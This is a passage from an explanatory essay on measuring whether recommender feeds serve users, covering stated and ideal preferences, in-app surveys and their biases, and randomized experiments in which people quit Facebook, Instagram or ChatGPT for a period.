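The recommender that picked articles people actually wanted did better in the first two rows, and the one that picked articles they would ideally have wanted did better in the other four. An operator that chose between them by clicks would pick the one whose readers thought less of the service afterwards, while an operator that chose by whether people felt better off would pick the one they enjoyed less. The experiment cannot determine how much enjoyment a given gain in feeling better off is worth, so the claim in the paper's title holds only when the recommenders are judged by whether people felt better off.

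All participants had to read the recommended article, including those who had turned it down. This kept the comparison fair, because otherwise only the people who had accepted a recommender's article would have rated it. But on a real service, 60% of the people offered the ideal article would have skipped it and gained nothing from it. Khambatta and colleagues looked for evidence that the benefits were limited to people who had chosen to read, and found none. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, so the ratings show that a recommender can raise people's opinion of the last few minutes. Maria took a longer view when she judged her winter, as did Nadia when she judged her night of boat videos.

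The choice of articles probably enlarged the effect, because Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten candidates partly because actual and ideal preferences diverged on them. In the training data, for people whose two recommendations would have differed, the ideal article scored about 4 points lower out of 100 than the actual-preference article on how much they actually wanted to read it, and about 15 points higher on how much they ideally wanted to read it. A general news feed may offer fewer chances to gain so much on ideal preference for so small a loss on actual preference.

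### Whether people know what they will like

People sometimes click to find out whether they are interested, so some clicks express neither an impulse nor a wish. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 people and found that nearly all of them had hesitated over recommended items. Respondents also described continuing with items after realizing they did not want them. Most recommenders count these clicks as successes. When Zou and colleagues had a large video platform treat them differently from real interest, the next-day return rate rose by up to 0.67%. This gain in engagement shows that the operator had misread the clicks, but not that users were better off.

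If people are so often unsure, their stated preferences might be no better than guesses. Psychologists have found that people are poor at forecasting their own enjoyment, and recommenders can draw on the reactions of thousands of similar people. The best test of this comes from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage to predict how they would rate films they had not seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared those predictions with the members' later ratings and with the predictions of several recommenders.

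Members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions, and between 0.54 and 0.59 for stronger recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on up to 33 million ratings, including everything the member had rated before making the guess. On average the guesses missed by 0.61 stars out of five, compared with 0.72 for the best recommender. Adding a member's guess to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the forecast's squared error by 26%, so people evidently knew something about their own taste that their past ratings had not revealed. For example, they may have disliked the trailer, or loved other films by the director without rating them.

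A feed has to put items in order but does not need to predict their exact scores. Chen and colleagues took pairs of films that a member eventually scored differently and checked whether each forecast had ranked the higher-scored film first. Members' own guesses were right for 72% of pairs on average, the trained recommenders for 64% to 67%, and MovieLens for 56%. The comparison included only 77 members, so the gap between people and the trained recommenders could be due to chance. On older films with many ratings, the recommenders did at least as well as the members. Asking people seems most useful when there is little data, as with an unfamiliar film or a taste someone has never expressed through ratings.

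Chen and colleagues had 26,020 guesses, but members rated the film at least a day later in only 551 cases, about 2%. People tend to watch films they expect to like, so the results are weak evidence about the many films that members guessed at but never saw. Predicting four stars might also have made a member more likely to give four. To check for this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members had rated at least a month earlier and then reported as unseen, presumably because they had forgotten them. The guesses correlated at 0.67 with those old ratings, which the guesses could not have influenced.

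The larger difficulty for an operator is that hardly anyone answers. MovieLens showed the question 3 million times, and members ignored it 98.8% of the time. Asking people a few questions when they join would not solve the problem, because members' earlier guesses about other films were no substitute for a guess about the specific film.

### Asking inside the feed

Many services let people adjust their feeds through a settings page or a "not interested" button, but few people use these controls for long. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people about their preferences while they scroll through YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user writes a preference in ordinary words, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it as something to see more of or to avoid. The software expands this into a short list of the videos the preference should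 cover. When it is unclear whether a video fits, the software asks the user on the spot and revises the list. It also suggests new preferences. For instance, if someone watches several video game clips in a row and then dislikes one, it offers to avoid such clips in future.

Compass then acts on the user's stated preferences by inserting and removing videos directly. It also simulates viewing behavior so that YouTube's own algorithm, which is designed to learn from clicks, will recommend what the user has asked for.

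Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people. Some used the full version, while the rest used one without prompts, in which they had to write preferences and start each adjustment themselves. Users of the full version revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times in the other group, equivalent to one revision among seven people. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49% of the feed and 59% of viewing time with the full version, against 20% and 21% without prompts. The two groups found their versions about equally easy to use, so the interruptions do not seem to have spoiled the scrolling.

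The gain in wanted videos is partly a product of the design, because Compass itself adds matching videos to the feed. The result shows that software can deliver what people ask for, but not that they are glad of it afterwards. With seven or eight people in each group, the trial could hardly settle whether they are, because it could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, and effects on wellbeing in this field are usually a small fraction of that.

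### What a stated preference cannot show

When someone asks for more documentaries, she may be predicting that she will enjoy them, or she may be hoping to become someone who does. The MovieLens guesses were predictions, which later ratings could prove wrong. A hope is harder to test. If she skips every documentary for a month, that counts against a prediction, but it may be exactly the behavior she wanted help changing. An operator cannot tell from the skips alone whether to show her fewer documentaries or keep recommending them.

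People may also give answers that make them seem sensible. The ideal-preference recommender built by Khambatta and colleagues was more likely than the other recommender to suggest personal finance tips, and less likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal. Few people would tell a researcher that ideally they would read about the scandal. People who read the finance tips may also feel they ought to call the time well spent. The wish to seem sensible could then raise both the stated preference and the rating that is supposed to check it.

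A stated preference is more convincing when stating it requires giving something up. The participants who set limits on their phones had to accept being locked out of their apps, and many gave up money to have the limits. Even so, a person can sincerely want something that is bad for others. The Twitter users who chose their own tweets kept about as many attacks on their political opponents as the algorithm had given them, which suggests that they either saw nothing shameful in wanting such tweets or did not mind admitting it.

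A preference stated in advance also leaves out what people would learn from the experience. Nadia could not have asked for videos on boat restoration before she knew they existed, and a man who asks for more political news may not know that it will keep him awake. Surveys that look back can pick up both the discovery and the lost sleep, if people remember them and connect them with what they watched.

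## Asking people afterwards

A survey that looks back can ask about one item, one session or several months of use. Questions about longer periods are closer to the one Altman promised to ask Sora's users, but their answers are harder to connect to specific ranking decisions.

| What people judge | Typical question or statement | When they answer | What the answers can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | "Is this post worth your time?" | Seconds later | Which posts and videos people value |
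| One session | "I feel regret about this phone use session" | On closing the app, or that evening | Which apps, features and times of day people regret |
| Weeks or months | How satisfied are you with the service, or with your life? | At the end of the period | Specific bad experiences and very large effects |

### Questions about one item

Facebook has asked users several questions about individual posts. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) describes asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them. In 2019 the company began asking whether a post was worth the person's time, and it announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) that it would show people more of the links it expected them to find worthwhile. YouTube said in a 2021 post on its recommendation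 system that it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time they spend on videos they rate four or five as "valued watchtime".

People answer these questions with little hindsight. Someone who has just finished a video knows whether they enjoyed it but not whether they will be tired tomorrow, and they are probably still in the mood that made them click. Gupta (2021), a product director at Facebook, argues in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that people still give these answers largely outside their immediate reaction to a post. Deciding whether a post was worth the time does take more thought than tapping "like", even if only a few seconds separate the two.

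The wording of a question affects the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Participants had found it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, and thought "worth your time" was a low bar that hardly separated good posts from very good ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". People also answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" An operator can therefore try wordings until one supports a decision it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation.

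### Regret about a session

For *Reflect, not Regret* (2021), Cho, Choi and colleagues followed 29 Android users for a week on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk. They logged which feature each person was using, asked whether the person regretted using it, and held interviews afterwards. Three kinds of feature stood out:

- Feeds of followed accounts encouraged habitual checking, which soon stopped being rewarding.
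- Recommendations next to a feature that people open on purpose, such as the suggested posts beside Instagram's search, distracted them from what they had come to do.
- Feeds of very short videos kept them watching "just a bit more", much like the impulsive runs in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

People could regret some features of an app and value others, so a single rating of the app would have hidden the difference.

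In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) captured the phone screens of 17 people every five seconds and had a language model classify about 34,000 of the images. Participants most regretted viewing recommended content and comments. When they opened a social app to communicate, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, though this raised their regret only slightly.

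In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues surveyed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, as they closed social media apps, and collected answers on 1,445 sessions. Regret correlated at 0.48 with having spent longer than intended and at only 0.20 with the actual length of the session. But participants reported how long they had intended to spend in the same survey as their regret, so someone who regretted a session may have remembered planning a shorter one than they really had. Asking for the intended time when the app opened would have avoided this problem.

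These researchers disagreed about when to ask. Guo and colleagues waited until 8 p.m., partly because people may need time to compare a session with what else they could have done. Ahmed and colleagues asked immediately, and found that within the first hour, regret did not depend on how quickly people answered. Neither study can show what participants would have said a month later. Psychologists have found that people tend at first to regret things they did, and later to regret things they didn't do. A woman who regrets an evening's scrolling that night may decades later regret never having learned Italian, without connecting the two.

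The studies had small samples and did not randomly assign people to features. People often open a feed to put off work, so some of their regret may be about the work. The findings can help identify features to test, but they do not show how much regret each feature causes.

### Questions about months

Narrow questions work better than broad ones over long periods. Meta ran a regular survey on whether people had encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days, and answers to such questions often change when the ranking changes. Measures of general wellbeing rarely do. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a new ranking meant to encourage "meaningful social interaction". It compared people who had the ranking with a group that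 had gone without it for six months, and again found no difference in general wellbeing.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking typically move broad measures by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting 0.02 SD takes about 39,000, again with an 80% chance of success. Only the largest services can run tests of this size, and even they can't run one for every adjustment to the weights. An average change of 1% across all users could also come from a 10% change among a tenth of them and no change among the rest.

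### Turning a few answers into a ranking

Item surveys are easier to use because an operator can predict the answers of people it never asked. The process has four steps:

1. The software picks random occasions on which someone has seen an item, ideally including items they skipped.
2. It shows the person one optional question. Most ignore it. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), the share who clicked on the questionnaire was under 2%.
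3. Engineers train a model to predict the answer from the item's features, the person's history and the existing predictions of likes, comments and watch time.
4. The model makes a prediction for every candidate item, and the software adds it to the ranking score.

In its simplest form:

new score = engagement score + (weight × probability of a favorable answer)

In the earlier ranking example, a clip of two people quarreling scored 0.90 on engagement and a cooking lesson scored 0.40. Suppose the survey model predicts a 20% chance that the user will call the quarrel worth their time and a 70% chance that they will say the same of the lesson. If the survey prediction has a weight of 1.5, the lesson ranks first, by 1.45 to 1.20, but if the weight is 0.5, the quarrel does, by 1.00 to 0.75. An operator can therefore truthfully announce that it ranks by survey answers while giving them too little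 weight to change what most people see.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a sum of this form at TikTok that includes predictions of whether viewers would dislike a video or call it inappropriate. After launch, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

Another approach is to act only on fairly confident predictions. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that raises a video's score if the predicted chance of a favorable answer is above 0.76, lowers it if the chance is below 0.38, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Such caution makes sense because the predictions are often poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. YouTube monitors its own model by checking its predictions against answers kept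 out of the training data.

### What the published tests found

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives unusually detailed results from a survey that asked viewers of Reels, the company's short-video feed, how well a video matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches that Meta's older rules had identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised that share to 63.2%. It also identified 66.1% of the videos that viewers considered a match, up from 45.4% with the older rules.

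Meta then tested the new ranking on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The company also reports that more people kept coming back, but gives no figure.

The better ratings partly result from the method, because Meta trained the model to find videos that would score well on the same question it then used to judge the result. The evidence would be stronger if people also gave better answers to a different question, or to the same one a week later. People also don't always endorse watching what interests them. Nadia's night of boat videos matched her interests perfectly, but she came to regret it.

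Retention has a similar weakness. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions: whether the video was worth the viewer's time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. A model without any survey answers correctly predicted whether users would come back the next day for 78% of them. Adding the answers about returning raised this to 83%, while the answers to the other two questions brought no significant improvement.

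Return visits are a form of engagement, so asking people whether they will return is not necessarily a better way to measure value. A person who expects to relapse tomorrow can truthfully answer "very likely". Answers to the "worth your time" question may fail to predict return visits because people come back to things they do not consider worth their time. Bakhshi and colleagues write that their results do not establish longer-run value to users.

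For 14 days, Meta's ranking included predictions of how people would answer the question about returning. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. Two weeks may be too short to judge even retention. When Facebook removed several measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys were not. In 2024, the researchers knew of no clear public evidence on whether such a correlation exists.

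### Who replies

Suppose 10,000 people use an app and half are satisfied. If 8% of the satisfied users answer a survey and 4% of the others do, the operator receives 400 favorable answers and 200 unfavorable ones, so satisfaction appears to be 67%. Sending the survey to a million people would reduce the margin of error, but at the same response rates the estimate would still be 67% instead of 50%.

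If the operator knew both response rates, it could correct the result by counting each favorable answer as 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 people and each unfavorable one as 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, which gives 5,000 on each side. But it cannot see how satisfied the users who don't reply are, so it can only estimate who tends to reply using data it does have, such as age, country and past activity. Yu and colleagues do this at TikTok, where one of the best predictors is how many surveys a person has answered before.

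Reweighting works if, for example, younger users are both more satisfied and more willing to reply. But if satisfaction itself makes people more likely to reply, satisfied users will be overrepresented in every age group, and reweighting the groups will still give 67%. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) shows that reweighting can even add bias in such cases, and proposes using the timing of replies to detect the problem.

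A biased survey can still be useful for comparing two rankings. If a new ranking raises true satisfaction from 50% to 55% and response rates stay the same, the survey result rises from 67% to 71%, which overstates satisfaction but correctly shows an increase. However, the result would also rise to 71% if true satisfaction stayed at 50% and the new ranking only raised the response rate among satisfied users from 8% to 10%. Operators should therefore check whether response rates changed along with the ratings.

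Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to measure the bias directly in customer support. Customers rated only about 6% of the 8,880 conversations, so the researchers had a language model score the text of every conversation. Average satisfaction was 3.62 out of five in the rated conversations and 2.91 overall. The comparison depends on how well the model estimates satisfaction, and its scores correlated at 0.65 with customers' own ratings. The researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the scores. Feeds may differ from customer support, but the study shows how misleading the ratings of the few who reply could be.

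### What people remember

People who do reply may misremember what they are judging. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which made it slightly less painful. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

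Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman found a similar pattern with film clips the same year. Participants rated pleasant and unpleasant clips while watching them and again afterwards. The later ratings depended mainly on the most intense moment and the last one (the peak-end rule), and the length of the clip made little difference (duration neglect).

Suppose a viewer enjoys three videos at 8, 7 and 2 out of 10 and then stops. Under a simple version of the peak-end rule, she remembers the session as the average of its peak and its end, (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5. If she instead watches three more videos at 2 and a final one at 5, her average enjoyment falls from 5.7 to 4, but her remembered enjoyment rises to 6.5. An operator that trained its ranking on end-of-session ratings could learn to save a good video for when it expects people to leave, even if everything before it is dull.

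Duration neglect also makes it harder to interpret the finding that regret depends only weakly on session length. Long sessions may be no worse than short ones, or people may give little weight to length when they look back. Asking whether a session was worth the time at least encourages them to consider how long it was. Showing them the length next to the question would help more.

People also tend to favor what they chose. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as a toaster and a desk lamp, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked for new ratings. Ratings of the chosen item rose and ratings of the rejected one fell. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that some of this shift would appear even if nobody's taste had changed, because the choice reveals which item a person had slightly preferred all along. Memory also appears to play a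 part. In experiments that Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson published in 2000, people who had chosen between two options, such as two job candidates, later tended to attribute the good features to the one they had picked and the bad features to the other.

If the same applies to apps, people may think better of a video they chose from a menu than of the same video played automatically. They may also defend an app because they have spent hundreds of hours on it. A survey of its users would then overstate how much they had gained.

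### A comparison nobody has lived through

People can easily compare a session they regret with what they could have done instead, because they know what an extra half-hour of sleep is like. It is much harder to judge whether an app made the past six months better, because they don't know what those months would have been like without it.

A woman of 24 who has used Instagram since she was 14 has never been an adult without it. If asked whether it has left her better off, she might think back to life before she joined, but she was a child then. She might compare herself with friends who don't use it, but they may always have been less interested in other people's lives. Or she might recall a week when her phone was broken, though a week is too short to form new habits, and everyone she knew was still making plans on Instagram. She can still answer sincerely and confidently, but her answer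 will be a theory about how the app has affected her.

Facebook's 2018 survey avoided such guesswork about its new ranking, because the company could compare two groups' answers about their own lives.

### Why noisy answers can still help

Supporters of surveys accept most of these faults and reply that clicks have worse ones. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". If Facebook hadn't asked, it would have counted that engagement as success. Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers about returning overlapped little with any of the usual engagement signals, so the answers added information that likes and watch time lacked. Cunningham and colleagues consider wider use of item surveys and better measures of quality the two most promising near-term improvements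 available to platforms.

The reply is convincing for random errors, which cancel out over many answers, but not for errors that all point the same way. If people overrate personal finance tips because they want to seem sensible, a million answers will overrate them as much as a hundred. YouTube notes another limit, which is that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The company overrides satisfaction in such cases.

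Even so, a crude survey question can reveal a difference between feeds that behavior alone does not. Omar watched an average of 14 clips a night under each of two feeds, but one left him far better off. Suppose 90% of viewers like him consider an evening with the better feed worthwhile, compared with 50% for the worse one, and 30% of all respondents accidentally give the wrong answer. The survey would then show 66% and 50% calling the evening worthwhile. About 300 answers for each feed would be enough to tell the two apart. More data on average session length would not help, because the average is the same under both feeds.

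## Taking the service away: deactivation experiments

The woman who has used Instagram since she was 14 can only guess what her adult life would be like without it. If a researcher pays her to stay off it for a month, she experiences a little of that life. If the researcher chooses at random who leaves, they can also compare the people who left with those who stayed.

### How the design works

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, describe paying Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, ending just after the midterm elections of November 2018. Participants had answered Facebook ads for a study of internet browsing that did not mention giving anything up. The experiment had five steps:

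1. Each person named the smallest payment they would take to stay off Facebook for four weeks, their willingness to accept.
2. Chance determined who received an offer high enough to make them leave.
3. Software checked the leavers' public profile pages about four times a day to confirm that their accounts were inactive.
4. After four weeks, everyone answered questions about their mood, their use of time, the news and politics, and named a price for staying off Facebook for four more weeks.
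5. The researchers tracked who went back to Facebook and asked how much they used it.

People bargaining over a payment usually ask for more than they would accept, so the first step needs a rule that rewards honesty. A computer fixed each person's offer before they named a price. If the offer was above the price, the person had to leave Facebook and received the full offer, and if it was below, they stayed and got nothing.

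Suppose Elena would need $60 to make up for the trouble and missed news of a month off Facebook. If she asks for $90 and the offer is $75, she misses a deal that would have left her $15 better off. If she asks for $40 and the offer is $50, she has to leave for $10 less than she needs. Asking for more can never raise the payment, so her best answer is $60.

People must also believe that someone will hold them to the deal, because anyone who expects to keep using an app in secret can name a low price for giving it up. In an earlier study that Allcott and colleagues discuss, the researchers chose ten people whose abstinence they would enforce, but only one gave them permission to do so. Surveys often offer a real deal to only a few respondents. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), one person in 100 had a chance to be paid for a month off Instagram.

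The 2018 experiment also used its offers to randomly assign people to leave or stay. About a third of participants were offered $102, and nearly all the others were offered $0. Elena, who wanted $60 to leave, would leave if offered $102 and stay if offered $0, so chance alone decided which she did. The researchers excluded the 39% of participants who wanted $102 or more, because they would have stayed either way. That left 580 people with an offer to leave and 1,081 without one. The leavers' accounts were inactive on 90% of checks, and all but 24 of the 1,661 people completed the final survey.

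The design produces four kinds of evidence about later judgment:

| Evidence | What it shows | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | How people's lives went, compared with the control group's | 0.09 SD better |
| Price of another break | What people think they would lose by leaving again | Up to 14% lower |
| Later use | What people do when free to return | 23% less time on the app, by their own report |
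| Opinion of the break | Whether people endorse having left | About 80% said it was good for them |

The well-being result is the only one that does not require people to judge Facebook or the break. The other three depend on what people learned from the break and how they interpret it.

### Four weeks without Facebook

People who left the service freed up an average of an hour a day. They reported spending more time with friends and family, more time watching television alone, and less time on other social media.

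Their well-being improved slightly. Life satisfaction rose by 0.12 SD and happiness by 0.08 SD, while anxiety fell by 0.10 SD and depression by 0.09 SD. The researchers also texted everyone daily to ask how they felt at that moment. Those answers improved by 0.06 SD at most, and chance could explain the difference. The evidence of a benefit therefore comes mainly from people's recollections of the previous four weeks, which are subject to errors of memory.

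Even so, the experiment corrected a larger error. Before it began, heavier users reported lower well-being, and treating that correlation as the effect of Facebook would have produced an estimate of 0.23 SD, well over twice the experimental result. Unhappy people may spend more time on Facebook. The benefits of leaving were also larger for people who started out less happy or with less of a social life offline.

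Deactivation also affected people's news knowledge and political views, which questions about well-being would not detect. People spent 15% less time on news, and an index of their news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. They scored only about 0.14 points lower on a ten-question quiz, from an average of 7.26. An index of political polarization fell by 0.16 SD, mostly because people saw less news that favored their own side and because their opinions on issues moved toward the center. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican on those issues narrowed by about 8%. Neither feelings about the opposing party nor voter turnout changed significantly. Someone who wants to be well informed might count the lost knowledge against the break even if it made her happier.

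### Why people who liked the break still wanted payment

Before leaving Facebook, participants valued four weeks of access at $180 on average, with a median of $100, after weighting to resemble American users in general. Multiplied by an estimated 172 million American users, the average implies a benefit of $31 billion every four weeks.

To see whether a break changed this valuation, Allcott and colleagues asked participants twice how much they would need to be paid to take a second four-week break, once at the start and once after the first break had ended. The control group's price rose, perhaps because Thanksgiving was approaching. The leavers' price fell, by $14 to $18 (about 14%) relative to the control group's. If the same cut applied to everyone, the $31 billion would shrink to about $27 billion. A company could cite the experiment as evidence that Facebook is worth billions to its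 users, while a critic could cite the 80% who said that leaving was good for them.

On a scale from −5 to 5, with 0 as neutral, the leavers rated their four-week break 2.3 on average. The control group, who deactivated for only 24 hours, rated theirs 1.9. A single day can hardly have done nearly as much good as four weeks, so both ratings are probably inflated by a general belief that time away from Facebook is healthy. Before the experiment, two-thirds of participants agreed that people who used Facebook less would soon realize they didn't miss it. The leavers ended up slightly less convinced of this than the control group.

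The prices have problems too. Once the leavers learned they would get $102, they asked for much more for the second four weeks than for the first. Some explained that eight weeks away would take more arranging than four, but others seem to have taken the $102 as a guide to what a break was worth. People also demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as the students with the coffee mugs did. In a hypothetical survey that Sunstein published in 2019, the median respondent would have paid $1 a month for Facebook but wanted $59 a month to go without it.

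The two answers can also both be right. One participant said in an interview that she felt less stressed and more content, and had not missed Facebook at all. Another, an introvert who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off from people she liked. Even someone who is calmer without Facebook may want compensation for missing a relative's birthday photos or a local group's announcements, because she cares about more than feeling calm.

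What people did after the experiment is also hard to interpret. A month later, the leavers reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's records, the reduction was only 8% and could be due to chance. Account records are firmer evidence. A week after the experiment, 11% of the leavers still had inactive accounts, compared with 3% of the control group. After nine weeks the shares were 5% and 2.5%, so most people who said the break was good for them had gone back.

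Lower use may reflect only a weakened habit, as in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, rather than a judgment about the service. Some of the people who left Facebook changed their use more deliberately, by deleting the app from their phones or by visiting their groups and skipping the news feed.

### Before the 2020 election

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment run two years later, before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Meta's researchers took part and the company deactivated the accounts, but the academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

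All participants had agreed to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. A random 27% were to stay away for six weeks and the rest, the control group, for only the first week. Because the control group also took a break, everyone knew they were in a deactivation study, which reduced the risk that one group would answer differently just because it had been asked to quit. In the final survey, people said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. By then the control group had been back for five weeks, so the survey compared four weeks away with four weeks of normal use.

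An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and 0.041 SD for those who left Instagram. The Facebook gain would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Averaged over both services and all three emotions, the effect was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the threshold the researchers had set in advance once they corrected for the chance of false positives across the 61 outcomes they tested, most of them political.

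Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, while the gains from leaving Facebook were concentrated among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the patterns need confirming.

About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phone use. Among them, people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes a day less on their phones, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes. The experiments therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps, rather than with time away from the phone. A harm that all these services share would hardly appear in the results, because people replaced one source of it with another.

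### Smaller trials that disagree

The same paper compares its results with those of seven earlier experiments, including the one from 2018. Their estimates range from 0.02 SD, in a trial with 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in one with 140. The precision-weighted average is 0.11 SD. Small trials can produce very large estimates by chance, and if researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results, the published average will be too high.

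Reviews that pool many trials have not settled the size of the effect. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covers ten studies of complete breaks, with 4,674 people in total. The review found no significant effect on positive emotion, negative emotion or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, found a benefit they considered small.

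The most favorable review is *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, which pools 35 experiments on limiting social media use or stopping it completely. On average, well-being improved by 0.36 SD, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.63, and symptoms of depression improved by 0.22 SD. Most participants were of college age. The review required a control group with no restrictions, which would rule out the 2020 experiment, and its 7,160 participants are less than a quarter of the number who finished that experiment. For several outcomes, chance explains less than a quarter of the variation between studies, so a single average is a poor guide to what would happen with a particular app and group of people.

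Some trials found no benefit. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes one in which up to four weeks of abstinence had no effect on daily well-being or loneliness. In another, Collis and Eggers limited students to ten minutes of social media a day for nine weeks and found no effect on their well-being or grades. The students had switched to instant messaging and spent as much time on their devices as before.

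Other trials found harm. *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?* (Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who cut back on digital media in general felt more satisfied and less lonely, while those who cut back only on social media became more mindful but had more negative emotions. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* summarizes a trial by Vally and D'Souza in which abstainers became lonelier and their well-being fell, evidently because a social app is some people's main way of keeping company.

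Most of this evidence comes from North America and Western Europe. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Ašimović and colleagues had people leave Facebook for a week in 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. As in the United States, people who left knew less about the news, but they also had less favorable views of other ethnic groups than people who stayed. Facebook may have been the only regular contact some of them had with those groups. In *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (2025), Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues plan to test two weeks of reduced use with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. They have run pilots in three countries.

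### Two weeks without AI assistants

The first deactivation experiment on AI assistants took place between May and July 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to abstain for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from other devices. The researchers had to rely on participants to report using other assistants on their phones.

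Abstainers' loneliness fell by 0.10 SD relative to the control group. They also reported more in-person contact and more social support, and their working time did not differ significantly. Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not company. Some abstainers said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues, which may explain why they felt less lonely. In their written answers, about 42% of abstainers described better social interactions, and about as many noticed little or no change.

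Abstaining had no significant effect on emotional state. But Zhao and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020, which was a fifth of that size.

Two weeks after the break, 442 people answered a further survey. The abstainers were less lonely than the control group by 0.16 SD. The follow-up included fewer people and used a different statistical method, so this does not show that the benefit had grown. The abstainers also said they were using AI much less, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. As with the iPhone users in 2018, the reported change was clearer than the change in the records. The smaller sample could partly explain this, but people who have just completed a break may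 also want to believe that it changed their habits.

Only 74% of the control group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 86% of the abstainers, who expected an $80 bonus. The experiment would overstate the benefit if the control participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, and understate it if they were lonelier. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of people who dropped out and got similar results, but the adjustment could not account for unmeasured differences.

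Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it for more hours a day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants become part of people's routines over time. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since nobody was randomly assigned to start early.

### Volunteers who know what they are giving up

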